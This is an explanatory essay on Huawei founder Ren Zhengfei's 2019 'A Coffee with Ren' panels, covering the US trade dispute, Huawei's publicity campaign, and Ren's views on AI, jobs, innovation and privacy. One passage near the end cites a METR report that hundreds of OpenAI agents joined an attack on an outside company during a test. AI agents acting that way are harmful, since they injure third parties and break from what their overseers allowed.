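# Ren Zhengfei's "A Coffee with Ren" conversations of 2019

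## The three conversations and the dispute behind them

*A Coffee with Ren* was a series of public conversations that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei held in its home city, Shenzhen, in June, September and November 2019. In each one, Ren Zhengfei, the company's founder and chief executive, spoke with two invited outsiders and one Huawei colleague, with a television journalist as moderator. They discussed artificial intelligence, mobile networks, privacy and trade before an audience of reporters and guests. The American government had by then restricted Huawei's access to American technology, and that dispute comes up throughout all three conversations, even when the nominal subject is something else.

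### Huawei and the American case against it

Ren was 74 at the start of 2019. He had served in the engineering corps of the Chinese army, where by his own account he set up a factory for synthetic clothing. He left the army in 1982 and founded Huawei in 1987. Barrett (2019), in *Huawei Founder Ren Zhengfei Breaks Silence as Global Pressures Mount*, described the company as the world's largest manufacturer of telecoms equipment and its second-largest seller of smartphones. The dispute was mainly about base stations (the radio units on masts and rooftops that phones connect to) and the core networks behind them, which Huawei sold to phone companies, or carriers, in some 170 countries. Huawei has never sold shares to the public. Ren held 1.4 per cent and a union body held the rest on behalf of employees, but who controlled the company remained in dispute.

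Carriers were then beginning to build 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. A new generation arrives roughly every ten years, and this one carries more data than 4G, with less delay, and connects far more devices at once. Machines benefit from this more than phones do. Detlef Zuehlke, a German automation engineer and a guest in November, called 5G a game-changer for industry but added that it could leave factories vulnerable to outside threats. Huawei's lead came partly from its choice of frequencies. In Huawei's *A Coffee with Ren III* (2019), the transcript of the November session, Ren said the company bet on centimetre waves, while the United States chose millimetre waves, which offer more bandwidth but reach only a short distance.

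American officials warned that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment for espionage or sabotage. They feared backdoors, hidden ways into equipment or software that let someone bypass its security. As Barrett set it out, though, much of the case concerned who could give Huawei orders. Ren had been in the army and belonged to the Communist Party, and China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and individuals to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. Ren told reporters in January that no one had ever asked Huawei for information about a client. He was less forthcoming about what would happen if someone did, suggesting only that he would sooner close the company than violate a client's privacy.

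On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and sixty-eight of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List, which names organisations that no one may supply with American goods or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), published in the Federal Register five days later, cited "reasonable cause to believe" that Huawei had acted against American national security or foreign policy interests. The licence requirement also covered re-exports, so a European firm needed a licence to pass an American chip on to Huawei. The Bureau restored part of the trade with a temporary licence, valid for ninety days from 20 May, but Huawei's new phone that autumn, the Mate 30, came without Google's applications.

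### The publicity campaign of 2019

Ren had seldom spoken to journalists before 2019. On 15 January he met reporters in Shenzhen, his first meeting with the foreign press in three years, and he gave interviews often after that. Chen, Yin and colleagues collected 27 of the interviews he gave between January and August, about 314,000 words of transcript, for *How do Firm Strategic Leaders Cope with Environmental Uncertainty?*

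The change followed a family crisis as well as a corporate one. In December 2018, Canadian police had arrested Ren's daughter Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud. In Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media* (May 2019), a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV suggested to Ren that he had begun talking to journalists inside and outside China because the public felt Huawei was at its lowest point.

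Ren's own account, in September, was more commercial. He said that at the start of the crisis nobody believed Huawei would survive. Such doubt is serious for a company whose customers build networks to last for years. So Huawei showed visitors its full staff buses, then its full canteens, and then its production lines. Ren openly acknowledged that "the media also helps us a lot by reporting what we show them".

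The interviews were part of a wider effort. In late February Huawei bought full-page advertisements in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, with an open letter from Catherine Chen, a board director who would join Ren on stage in June. Hong Kong Free Press's *Don't believe everything you hear* (2019) takes its title from the advertisements' headline. The next day, according to KPBS's *Huawei Broadens Its Campaign To Win Over American Public And Media* (2019), a public relations firm invited a few American journalists to Shenzhen, with flights, hotel and food paid for.

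In March Huawei opened its tightly guarded factory floor to reporters. In remarks carried by the Taipei Times (2019), Christopher Balding, a China specialist at Fulbright University Vietnam, saw no change in the company's character, only a Communist-style attempt to pound its critics into submission. In *US hack feigns outrage at Huawei’s ‘bribe’*, Lo defended the free trips Huawei offered journalists, pointing out that many multinationals, including American ones, do the same.

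By September Ren thought the effort was paying off, and he told the audience that coverage had gone from very negative the year before to "almost good". The only figure he gave was a 69 per cent rise in visits to Huawei's offices, which is weak evidence of goodwill because he said the visitors came to find out whether the company was still running.

Chen and colleagues, at Peking University, read the interviews as an example of how a leader plans under uncertainty. They listed public strategy, corporate culture, personnel and development among the things Ren was trying to align. Calzati (2020), in *China, Africa, and the West*, examined how Huawei used Facebook and Twitter after the May listing, with Kenya as the main case.

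### The sessions

The first Coffee took place on 17 June, a month after the listing, and had no theme beyond its title. It lasted 100 minutes, according to Huawei's *A Coffee With Ren* (2019). Tian Wei, host of a talk programme on the Chinese state channel CGTN, moderated. Catherine Chen, who had worked at Huawei for 25 years, was the company's second speaker.

Both guests were Americans. George Gilder, a futurist and venture capitalist who once wrote speeches for President Nixon, came to propose blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries nobody can alter unnoticed, as a remedy for the internet's insecurity. Nicholas Negroponte co-founded the MIT Media Lab and was known for a project to give children $100 laptops. The two had known each other for forty years. They disagreed about politics and about whether people might one day learn French by taking a pill, but they agreed that their government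 was making a terrible mistake over Huawei.

CGTN streamed the event on YouTube and Twitter, both of which China blocks, so the intended audience was abroad. The next day, CGTN aired a 55-minute version, *A Coffee with Ren Zhengfei* (2019).

Huawei (2019) titled the second session, held on 26 September, "Innovation, Rules & Trust" and chose Christine Tan of the American network CNBC to moderate it. Ren and Zhang Wenlin, Huawei's head of corporate strategy, spoke with Jerry Kaplan, an American pioneer of pen and tablet computing who writes about AI, and Peter Cochrane, a British engineer and former chief technology officer of British Telecom. Kaplan let slip that the organisers wanted the panel to be "a bit argumentative", and to a degree it was. Zhang politely told him he was wrong to think data mattered more to AI than computing power.

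The third conversation, on 6 November, was titled "Digital Sovereignty, From Words To Action". Digital sovereignty is a state's right to decide how to manage the data and networks within its borders, and Germany was then drawing up rules of that kind. Stephen Engle of Bloomberg Television moderated, and Bloomberg carried the conversation live on its terminals. Zuehlke, the automation engineer, was a retired director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The other guest, Kishore Mahbubani, was a Singaporean who had spent 33 years in his country's foreign service, including time as ambassador to the United Nations, where he presided over the Security Council. He described the dispute as one between great powers, with Huawei as "a chicken caught between two elephants". Liu Fei, who led Huawei's research on 5G security, took the technical questions.

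The six guests differed on many points, but none defended the Entity List. Huawei put no American official on stage, and no independent security researcher who thought the danger was real, though either would have made for a harder conversation.

Press coverage of the June session varied. Chan, in *Two tech gurus come out in defense of Huawei*, reported the guests' arguments sympathetically. Fortune's *Is Tech Too Intertwined for Huawei to Fall?* (2019) mentioned the event briefly in a piece about the trade war and the American suppliers lobbying on Huawei's behalf. The technology site Gizmodo called it a public relations event and found it "pretty awkward".

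### The transcripts as evidence

Ren spoke Chinese, and readers abroad know his remarks mostly through Huawei's own English translations. CGTN's *Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei* (2019) provides a rough independent check for June, because it put some of the same remarks into English that day. Huawei (2019) has Ren asking people to be "tolerant" of innovation, while CGTN has "inclusive". He probably said *baorong*, which covers both. On intellectual property, CGTN quotes him as saying that Huawei "didn't, and will never steal", while in Huawei's version he calls the accusations groundless. The sense is much the same, but it would be unwise to base an argument on a single English word.

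Omissions are more serious. According to Gizmodo, reporters from Chinese state media got direct answers in June, but Tian began collecting questions in a batch when the first major American outlet had its turn. A CNN reporter asked about censorship, just after Ren had cited Google Maps, which China blocks, as proof of how much fish the country farms. Ren never answered. Huawei's text shows Tian collecting the last questions and includes three of them, but it leaves out CNN's.

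In Huawei's transcript, a questioner asked about falling phone sales abroad and whether American suppliers were still delivering, but Ren answered only about the phones. Negroponte's remark that "we don't trade national security" is identical in the transcript and in Gizmodo's report. The transcript is therefore probably accurate in what it includes, at least for the speakers of English, but incomplete.

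Several of the guests had ties to their host. Gilder had written the preface to *Built on Value*, a book about Huawei, and said yes when Tian told him he sounded like quite a fan. Negroponte told the audience that he had invited himself and had told Ren which day he could come. That may well be true, but he already had a connection to the company. *Huawei Ghostwrote Op-Ed for MIT Scholar*, an article in the conservative American outlet the Washington Free Beacon, lists Huawei as a corporate sponsor of the Media Lab from 2012 to 2017. MIT suspended its ties with the company in April 2019. On stage, Negroponte mentioned his fifteen years on the board of Motorola but not the sponsorship.

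The article's headline charge is less well supported. In May 2019 a column titled "Don't ban Huawei" appeared under Negroponte's name, and the Chinese state media outlet CGTN promoted it in *MIT scholar opposes U.S. Huawei ban*. A Huawei employee claimed on his LinkedIn profile to have ghostwritten the column. That claim is weak evidence of authorship, and neither man answered the reporter's questions.

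Zuehlke said openly that his network of 53 industrial partners worked closely with Huawei's laboratory in Munich, which sent the network the newest equipment to test. Huawei also had supporters in the audience. One questioner in September, who taught at Rutgers University, introduced himself as a "Huawei KOL", or key opinion leader, a marketing term for someone who promotes a company to a following.

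Whether Huawei paid its guests is unknown. Gizmodo asked what Gilder and Negroponte had received but got no response, and no public record of fees or travel costs has emerged for any of the six. Huawei probably at least covered their travel, as it offered to do for journalists that year. The Diplomat's *A Firsthand Account of Huawei's PR Drive* (2019) also describes a Huawei-funded film whose participants were offered an air ticket to China but no fee.

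Still, the moderators asked Ren hard questions. Tian asked him outright whether Huawei had installed backdoors, and a member of her audience raised the theft of trade secrets. Tan asked why there was so much distrust around what Huawei did. Engle remarked that he was the only American on the panel and that Bloomberg was impartial, then asked for a categorical denial of backdoors. He later told Mahbubani that he seemed to be dismissing the security concerns.

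Ren's replies were sometimes indirect. In November, he answered the backdoor question by talking about quantum computers, counterfeit banknotes and car crashes before promising that Huawei would "never do anything that is out of line". On China's cybersecurity law, he said he was in no position to comment. An audience member had already told him that he never answered the host's sharp questions directly. Ren had replied that his media manager was sitting right there and that she would signal what he could and could not say.

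## What Ren expected from AI and computing

When Tian asked the June panel what kind of future they saw, Ren chose artificial intelligence. He said it would be the biggest driving force in society for the next 20 to 30 years and would add to human abilities without replacing them. According to Huawei's June transcript, he reasoned that trains were getting faster and networks more complicated, and that no individual mind could cope with running them. Much of what he said about AI in 2019 follows from this equipment maker's view of it.

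### An extension of human ability

Ren expected AI to handle tasks with a certain answer at the "edge", meaning in or near the phone, camera or machine that produces the data. Uncertain tasks would go to central computers for what he called "fuzzy processing", where the AI might get things right or wrong and would learn along the way. In an example from Huawei's own business, he said engineers could already maintain networks remotely and questioned the need to send people up towers.

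Ren gave a better example of AI extending what people can do on 14 November 2025, when he met winners of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). National University of Singapore's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025) gives the minutes. In Tibet's herding areas, he said, someone can pass a small ultrasound probe over a patient's abdomen, and a centre 3,000 kilometres away in Shenzhen checks the data for a parasitic disease of the liver. Those areas have little ultrasound equipment of their own. The tower example is weaker because remote maintenance extends the engineer's reach but also removes the need for a climber.

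Ren's remarks later in the June session fit the idea of extension even less well. When Tian asked how he kept learning throughout his life, Ren replied that people learn more slowly than machines and eventually die. He said AI "cannot die in a traditional sense", so it could adopt Einstein's way of thinking, extract other good ways of thinking through machine learning, and keep improving them for thousands of years.

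Nobody regards a library as a rival, though it also outlives its authors, because it does no thinking. Ren's machine selects methods, calculates with them and revises them, and he mentioned no human supervisor. He added that problems which now need many people might in future need only a few. This fits with "extension" only if the ability being extended belongs to humanity as a whole. Ren probably meant that, since he went on to say that lifelong learning was a matter for society more than for the individual. On that reading, AI could still replace a great many people while extending humanity's ability.

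Ren did not draw that conclusion in June. He said that science-fiction writers had imagined the replacement of humanity, and that laws, religions and ethics would hold it in check. He said it would not happen or would be "very rare", which suggests that he was thinking of smaller cases than the replacement of all humanity.

### Why AI arrived when it did

In November Ren said that AI, an idea he dated back 70 or 80 years, had never been used intensively because the infrastructure was missing. According to Huawei's transcript of that session, the missing pieces were supercomputers for calculation, very large storage for data, and very fast connections. Fibre had already connected the world, but it was inconvenient, and he thought 5G might speed up AI's spread.

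He was right about calculation. Researchers had worked out many of the methods behind modern AI by the 1980s, but lacked the machines and data to make them work well. The case for fast connections is weaker. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that convinced many researchers in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards in a single computer. Networks mattered more for gathering data beforehand and for bringing AI to users afterwards. Ren's explanation also leaves out better algorithms, although in September he had listed them among the capabilities a country needs.

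By 2025 he was telling the story differently. He told the contest winners that AI went back to Alan Turing, that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had promoted it in the 1980s without getting a response, and that it gained traction only when Germany introduced Industry 4.0, a programme for networked factories. This account is less convincing than the one he gave in 2019, but it fits his view that AI belongs mainly in industry. He estimated that IT companies would contribute 2 per cent of the value AI creates and that the other 98 per cent would come from its use in mines, steelworks, hospitals and the like.

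Ren gave no source for that split, but he used coal to illustrate the kind of gain he had in mind. He said AI can make coal sorting 0.1 per cent more precise and invited his audience to multiply that by 4 billion tonnes, which gives 4 million tonnes. When a coach asked how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, Ren gave no date. He said the United States was pursuing that goal while China studied practical uses.

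### Chips, quantum computers and a flood of data

Ren made his broadest forecasts in September, when Tan asked which new technologies he saw coming. According to Huawei's transcript, he said society was on the eve of another explosion of theories and technologies. Chips would reach three nanometres and even one, and would keep evolving as Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, approached its limits. Genetics would make significant breakthroughs within two or three decades. Quantum computing would set off an explosion in the information society, and optical technologies would be widely used. He said several times that nobody could foresee the results, which makes most of these forecasts hard to test.

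The chips at least came quickly, as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, began volume production at three nanometres at the end of 2022. Three nanometres is a trade label for a generation of manufacturing, and the transistor gates on such a chip are more than 40 nanometres apart. Ren went on to imagine electronics with one-nanometre precision merging with genetic technology. He seems to have taken the label for a real size, since a strand of DNA is about two nanometres wide.

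Cochrane was bolder about quantum computers, which calculate with qubits, units that can hold a blend of 0 and 1. With 1,000 qubits, he said, "we effectively become gods". IBM built a chip with more than 1,000 qubits in 2023, but no such change followed because the qubits still made too many errors. Cochrane also said quantum computing would allow people to tackle protein folding. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's sister company DeepMind that ran on conventional chips, predicted the shapes of most of its test proteins with high accuracy.

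Ren was mainly interested in quantum computing's ability to break codes. In November he said that a quantum computer could crack in seconds a key that would take a supercomputer hundreds of thousands of years. He thought blockchain, the remedy Gilder had recommended to him in June, might be broken just as quickly. In 2025 he still considered quantum computers inevitable, and said of the world's encryption that "we will cross that bridge when we come to it". He said Huawei would not do the research itself but might buy a quantum computer when they existed.

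In the forecast closest to Huawei's business, Ren expected a flood of data like the flood in the disaster film *2012*. In September he said that 5G could carry relatively little of it and that even 800-gigabit-per-second optical links would not be enough. Six weeks later he said that 5G would have more than enough bandwidth for its users and that the world might not need another mobile system. He may have meant factories and data centres in September and people with phones later, but he did not say so.

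By 2025, Ren was predicting a surplus of computing power. When a doctoral student from Princeton asked how Huawei would cope with the restrictions on its components, he replied that researchers need not worry, because there would soon be more computing power than anyone could use. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) featured this reassurance in its headline. Ren's argument for it was weak. He said that nobody can predict demand and that it may not grow in a straight line, which is true, but demand could also accelerate.

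### One brain against a data centre

In June Gilder disputed the importance of machines. He had been studying connectomes, complete maps of the connections in a brain. He said that mapping a single human brain takes a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), as much as mapping the entire internet, but that the brain runs on 12 to 14 watts while the internet consumes "gigawatts, terawatts". He concluded that progress would come from unleashing six billion individual human brains, linked by Huawei's fibre and wireless.

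The zettabyte is roughly the size of the photographs needed to map a whole human brain, and the data describing the wiring itself would be far smaller. Researchers map brain tissue by cutting it into very thin slices and photographing each one with an electron microscope. A team from Harvard and Google did this for one cubic millimetre of human cortex and published the result in 2024. The images filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so its images would fill about 1.7 zettabytes.

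Gilder was in effect comparing pictures of a brain with a map of the internet. A list of the brain's connections would be much smaller than the pictures. The brain has some 86 billion neurons, so a 37-bit number is enough to label each one uniquely. Ten bytes can therefore hold the labels of the two neurons that a connection joins, plus a rough value for its strength. With about 100 trillion connections, the list would take up one petabyte, a millionth of Gilder's figure. Some estimates of the number of connections are ten times higher, and the list leaves out the brain's chemistry, but neither accounts for a millionfold difference.

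His point about energy holds up better, although the usual estimate for the brain is nearer 20 watts and "terawatts" is far too high for the internet, because all the world's power stations together averaged about three terawatts in 2019. The contrast has grown since then. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the largest site in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment alone. That would power about 79 million brains at Gilder's figure of 12 watts each.

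The ratio compares one person with a site that can serve huge numbers of people at once. Shared among 100 million simultaneous users, 946 megawatts would come to less than ten watts each. The figure is also a capacity, so it doesn't measure how much work the machines do or how well they do it. A brain needs a body to keep it alive and about twenty years of upbringing before it can do a professional's job, whereas a trained AI system can be copied in minutes.

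Negroponte replied that, whatever was true of computation, he could make more of it, but "I can't make more of the human brain". He also separated two projects that Gilder had treated as one: the classic AI of the 1960s and 1970s, which tried to match or beat a single brain, and the linking of 7.5 billion existing brains. His reply doesn't refute Gilder's point about efficiency, since the brain is still remarkably efficient. But Gilder was forecasting where progress would come from, and the advances in AI since 2019 have owed a great deal to people building more computation.

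More computation requires electricity, a subject Ren took up later. On 20 August 2026 he met the heads of China Huaneng, a state-owned power company. According to the company's account, relayed by the financial news site 金融界 in *任正非：中国发展人工智能具有两项重要基础优势* (2026), he said that electricity and telecommunications networks were China's two basic advantages in AI. Networks had been part of his explanation since 2019, but in the three Coffee conversations he had not listed electricity among the things AI needs.

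### Jobs and inequality

Ren answered concerns about AI and jobs in 2019 by arguing that AI would increase wealth. When Tan asked in September whether AI might displace workers, he said it would make society richer and more efficient and would "address the employment issue in a new way", but he did not say what that way was. In November he acknowledged the worry about AI replacing jobs but thought that any increase in a society's total wealth would benefit the society as a whole. That follows only if the increase is shared, and he discussed distribution only between countries, describing it as a solvable problem.

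The one concrete requirement he named was education. During the Industrial Revolution, he said, a worker with secondary schooling fit society's needs well, but in the AI era every country would have to raise the skills of its entire population. The history is doubtful, since most workers in the early factories had little schooling, but a growing need for skills is plausible. He also thought AI would let many small and medium-sized countries raise their production considerably.

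Later in the same session, an audience member asked whether AI would increase social inequality. Ren applied the question to countries and answered "Definitely". He said AI needs educated people, tens of thousands of high-performance computers, large-scale storage and fast networks. He compared a country with good software but no infrastructure to someone with a car but no roads. He expected the gaps between countries to widen faster, and wanted rich countries to help poorer ones with education.

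The two forecasts can both be true, because a small country can grow richer while falling further behind. But they conflict if the country cannot afford the infrastructure. In 2025 Ren offered a way around this problem when he advised a student from Indonesia and a professor from Belarus that their countries should concentrate on applying AI. If 98 per cent of the value really lies in applications, a country can do well with models built by others, as long as they keep supplying them.

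Kaplan, the American on the panel, had earlier called AI "simply a new wave of automation" and said it was not really about intelligence. In reply to an audience member's question, he cited Karl Marx to argue that automation substitutes capital for labour, so the owners of capital can collect most of the gains and inequality grows. He wanted economic policy to serve the general happiness and not just GDP growth.

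Kaplan was almost as optimistic as Ren about employment itself. He said earlier waves of automation had disrupted labour markets without abolishing work, because as people grew richer they wanted new things, and supplying those things created jobs. He added that change had slowed, and that nothing recent had transformed society as railways, electric light, television and the computer had. Economists such as Robert Gordon had made a similar argument using American productivity figures.

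Cochrane said that AI in 2019 was task-specific, like the early computers that companies bought only to run the payroll: "We don't have general-purpose AI yet!" Kaplan's lessons from the history of automation apply best to machines of that kind. A weaver replaced by a loom can move to work that looms cannot do. Displaced workers have fewer options when the machine can learn their next job too. By late 2026 a single AI model could write software, prove theorems and interpret medical images, so the limitation Cochrane described has largely gone. Kaplan may still prove right about employment, but past automation is now a poorer guide than it was when he spoke.

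### Ren's later remarks on jobs

Ren himself became more direct. Geopolitechs' *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei* translates his remarks at an earlier meeting with the programming contestants, on 14 October 2024. When a Swedish student asked whether AI would replace human jobs, Ren said that the new era would "certainly reduce the demand for human labor". He said the extra wealth would support people who lost their jobs, though they would earn less than those still working. Asked about the frontiers of technology, he mentioned the historian Yuval Harari's idea that AI might develop a soul, and said that for the next 30 years the world would still need humans, "just with fewer people involved". He added that sharing out the wealth was a matter for governments, not technical experts.

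A year later he was a little worried about it. He told the 2025 contestants that AI had already reduced software engineers' workload by about 30 per cent, and that the figure might reach 60 to 70 per cent. He proposed vouchers to pay for retraining, with empty schools and factories turned into training centres. If a factory with workers makes 100 units and one without them makes 120 in the same time, the country is richer and the workers are free to learn something else. He then asked why China was not automating faster, and answered that it needed to go slowly to keep society stable, although in 2019 he had wanted people to be tolerant of new technology.

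Some of these remarks have since reappeared with a new date. *任正非谈AI与就业* (手机风向标, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina labelled as AI-generated, says Ren told the Huaneng executives in August 2026 that AI could replace 70 per cent of software engineers. It also attributes to him the remarks about retraining vouchers and the 98 per cent figure. Neither the power company's account, as relayed by 金融界, nor the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's report of the meeting, *華為任正非：中國發展AI具有兩大基礎優勢* (2026), mentions jobs. The Sina article almost certainly attached remarks Ren made in 2024 and 2025 to a meeting about electricity.

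The article also changed the meaning of Ren's figure, from the workload of software engineers to the number of engineers AI would replace. If programming becomes cheaper, companies may order more of it and keep their staff, or order the same amount and dismiss people.

For some projects, Ren's upper figure already looks low. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how an AI system, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. But translating existing code suits AI unusually well, and most workplaces have changed much less. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) reports that 16 per cent of American employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026.

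## Fear of a new technology and distrust of a supplier

In September Kaplan told the panel that it was "conflating two issues": fear of a technology and concern about its supplier. He thought "trust" was too emotional a word for business. He said companies can deal with each other without trust, as long as each can predict what the other will do.

Ren had treated fear of a new technology and distrust of a supplier as one issue from the start. When Tan asked why there was so much distrust around Huawei, he replied, according to Huawei's transcript, that some people in the Industrial Revolution saw textile machines as devilry and tried to destroy them. That is a fair answer to people who think 5G masts cause cancer. Cochrane added that if mobile radio were dangerous, policemen would be queuing at the hospital. In the spring of 2020, arsonists attacked dozens of British masts over a false theory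 that 5G spread Covid-19. But Ren's answer does not address a government that considers 5G harmless and still does not want Huawei to build it.

### The argument for tolerance

Ren argued for tolerance by citing past errors. People had feared looms, thought that ghosts powered China's first trains, and rejected Copernicus's argument that the Earth goes round the sun. He said that only practice can show whether an invention does good, and that a society that judges inventions in advance will progress as slowly as people did in the Middle Ages. He concluded that "hypothetical fears" should not hold AI back. He even wanted leniency for innovators who go past the boundaries, "so that they will come back".

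Huawei had itself benefited from leniency. In the company's early years, the central government barred private businesses from employing more than eight people. Huawei already had more, but the local authorities let it carry on.

Ren's examples are all inventions that turned out well, so they cannot show how often early fears are right. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She had no proof of serious harm, but the evidence of its safety was thin. The drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, very few of them American.

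Restrictions contributed even to some of the successes. Ren recalled that almost everyone turned against China's high-speed railways after an accident near Wenzhou, and that nobody complains now. He did not mention that the government responded to the 2011 crash, which killed 40 people, by cutting train speeds, ordering inspections and suspending approval of new lines. The weavers weren't simply superstitious either. Ren said the machines did not deprive textile workers of their rights, but the earnings of English hand-loom weavers fell by more than half as power looms spread.

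Ren was right that nobody can fully judge a technology without trying it, but trials can be small and supervised. His example was gene editing, and he said experiments on a few people "may bring happiness to billions of people". Ten months earlier He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023, after trials with patients who had agreed to take part.

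The atomic bomb was an odd example for Ren to choose. He called it disastrous for humanity, but said that further research into nuclear theory would bring huge benefits through nuclear energy. Those benefits did not help the people killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments license and inspect nuclear power stations more strictly than almost any other business. Tolerance works well when people can undo a mistake. For example, the local authorities could have closed Huawei if it had turned out badly after hiring its ninth employee.

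A good reply on Ren's side is that nobody in 2019 could have written sensible rules for the AI that followed. Chatbots built on large language models reached the general public three years later, and much of what researchers know about their faults comes from people using them. Delaying a technology that would have helped people also does harm, and that harm is harder to see than an accident. Kaplan also pointed out that AI is software, which is easy to transport, and that American companies were giving it away. A country that held back alone would mostly slow its own progress.

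That is a strong argument against early bans, but it doesn't excuse anyone from studying the risks. Ren said that Huawei used AI mainly to improve its production and products, and that "we do not study the social or ethical implications". He did not expect the pessimists' ideas about AI to prove true for at least three decades. In June he had relied on laws, religions and ethics to keep AI from replacing humanity, but these depend on somebody finding out what the systems can do. Legislators cannot write a useful law about a danger that nobody has examined, and the companies that build the technology are in the best position to examine it.

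### Zhang's disagreement and Xu's later view

Zhang, Huawei's head of strategy, disagreed with Ren on stage. He wanted sociologists, scientists, regulators and technology companies to discuss AI openly and agree on a common framework. He said Huawei was already active in a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that gathers concerns about AI, so the company was paying more attention to the subject than Ren had suggested.

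Ren replied that people would never reach a consensus, no matter how many sat down together. He said everyone should speak, and society should then assess what they said. Zhang still argued that without a framework, people who don't understand the technology will cause a stir and those who do will refuse to share what they know. He held up a Mate 30 phone whose pages turned at a wave of the hand, and compared explaining it to revealing how a magic trick works.

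Both men were partly right. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed in a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A month later, the standards committee published a standard for how organisations should manage AI. So people can agree on more than Ren expected, though the declaration is not binding and the standard is voluntary.

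Huawei's position had changed by 2026. Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, said in Shanghai on 17 September that American developers had so much computing power that they might perceive risks Chinese developers could not (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier*, 2026). He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, while balancing development with risk management.

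Xu accepted that the danger might be real, which Ren had not done in 2019. But he kept Ren's premise that people learn what a technology does only by practice, and drew a stranger conclusion from it. If more powerful AI is more dangerous, building it to feel the danger is a risky way to learn. American developers were already publishing some of what they found, and according to Reuters, OpenAI had said that week that it would regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) describes one such case, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on an outside company during a test in July.

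Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), also thought, as Xu did, that people in American laboratories might see more dangerous things because progress there was further ahead. Still, the course Xu recommended would sell more of the equipment for training advanced AI, and Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of it. Xu said on the same day that Huawei could not make enough to meet demand.

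### Privacy and the cameras of Shenzhen

Ren was readier to accept rules about data, but when Tan suggested in September that privacy laws might slow innovation in the West, he agreed that excessive protection does more harm than good. He cited Shenzhen, where he said thieves on motorcycles had snatched purses from women some 18,000 times a year about ten years earlier. In 2018, he said, there were no such cases, and the police solved all 94 serious crimes. He added that cameras photographed him whenever he went for a drive, but even the police needed permission to see the pictures.

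He gave no source for the figures, and a count of exactly zero in a city of well over ten million people depends partly on how the police classify a theft. A large fall is plausible, but other changes in Shenzhen over that decade could also explain it. People stopped carrying much cash once they could pay by phone, and the city restricted the motorcycles that the thieves used. Ren himself mentioned that China's economy had improved and that people are more likely to do wrong when the economy is doing badly. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on cameras, most of it British and American, and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent where cameras were installed, compared with similar places without them. That is a worthwhile reduction, but much smaller than a fall from 18,000 to zero.

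Ren's limit on surveillance was that "no innocent people get hurt", but he didn't say who would check. In December 2020 the research firm IPVM published a 2018 Huawei document that recorded a test of face-recognition software. The software could alert the police when a camera picked out a Uighur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Huawei said it had only tested the software and nobody had used it in the real world. A company that doesn't study the social implications of AI is less likely to notice what is wrong with such a test.

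Kaplan proposed a stricter standard, under which people would know why an organisation collects their data, nobody would use it for anything else, and it would expire. He thought collecting data mattered less than how it was used and how long anyone kept it. He gave police work as one example of a use people might not want.

Ren wanted privacy law to restrain companies and criminals. He said he firmly supported the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and wanted a "very stringent" privacy law in China. He condemned people who sold expectant mothers' details to makers of infant formula, or phone numbers to scammers. But he also said that police officers and people with judicial power could control data.

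China passed a law much like that in August 2021. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to have consent or another legal ground to use personal data, and allows fines of up to 5 per cent of annual turnover. It permits cameras in public places only where public security needs them, and requires signs to warn people. It also covers government bodies, but they need not tell people how their data is used if that would hinder their duties. The European Union has a separate law on police data, which independent authorities enforce. Chinese citizens have much stronger protection against businesses than against the police, which is roughly what Ren had asked for.

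### Digital sovereignty

Ren applied the same idea to countries. He said in September that there was no universal standard for managing data and that each sovereign state should decide for itself. In November he endorsed Germany's proposal to keep data within its borders and to build its networks with equipment from several suppliers. China's cybersecurity law also requires data to stay in the country, but Zuehlke said German industry could choose whether to use the planned German cloud.

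Digital sovereignty suited Huawei as long as it meant the same tests for every supplier. In October 2019 Ren told Nordic journalists that he was not worried about more rules, and that they might bring Huawei opportunities if they were "only about stringent reviews". But a state with the right to manage its networks can also refuse a supplier. In July 2024 the German government and the country's carriers agreed that the carriers would remove Huawei's components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026.

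Ren compared a network with several suppliers to a thick wall of bricks from different countries. According to Huawei's November transcript, he said that an attack might destroy one brick without destroying the one behind it. Kaplan had recommended a version of this in September, called second sourcing. Using several suppliers protects well against sabotage, because one company's equipment can keep working when another's fails, but it does much less against spying. If messages pass through equipment from three companies, a backdoor in any one of them may be enough to expose who is talking to whom, and each added supplier is another place where a backdoor could be hidden.

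### Backdoors and British tests

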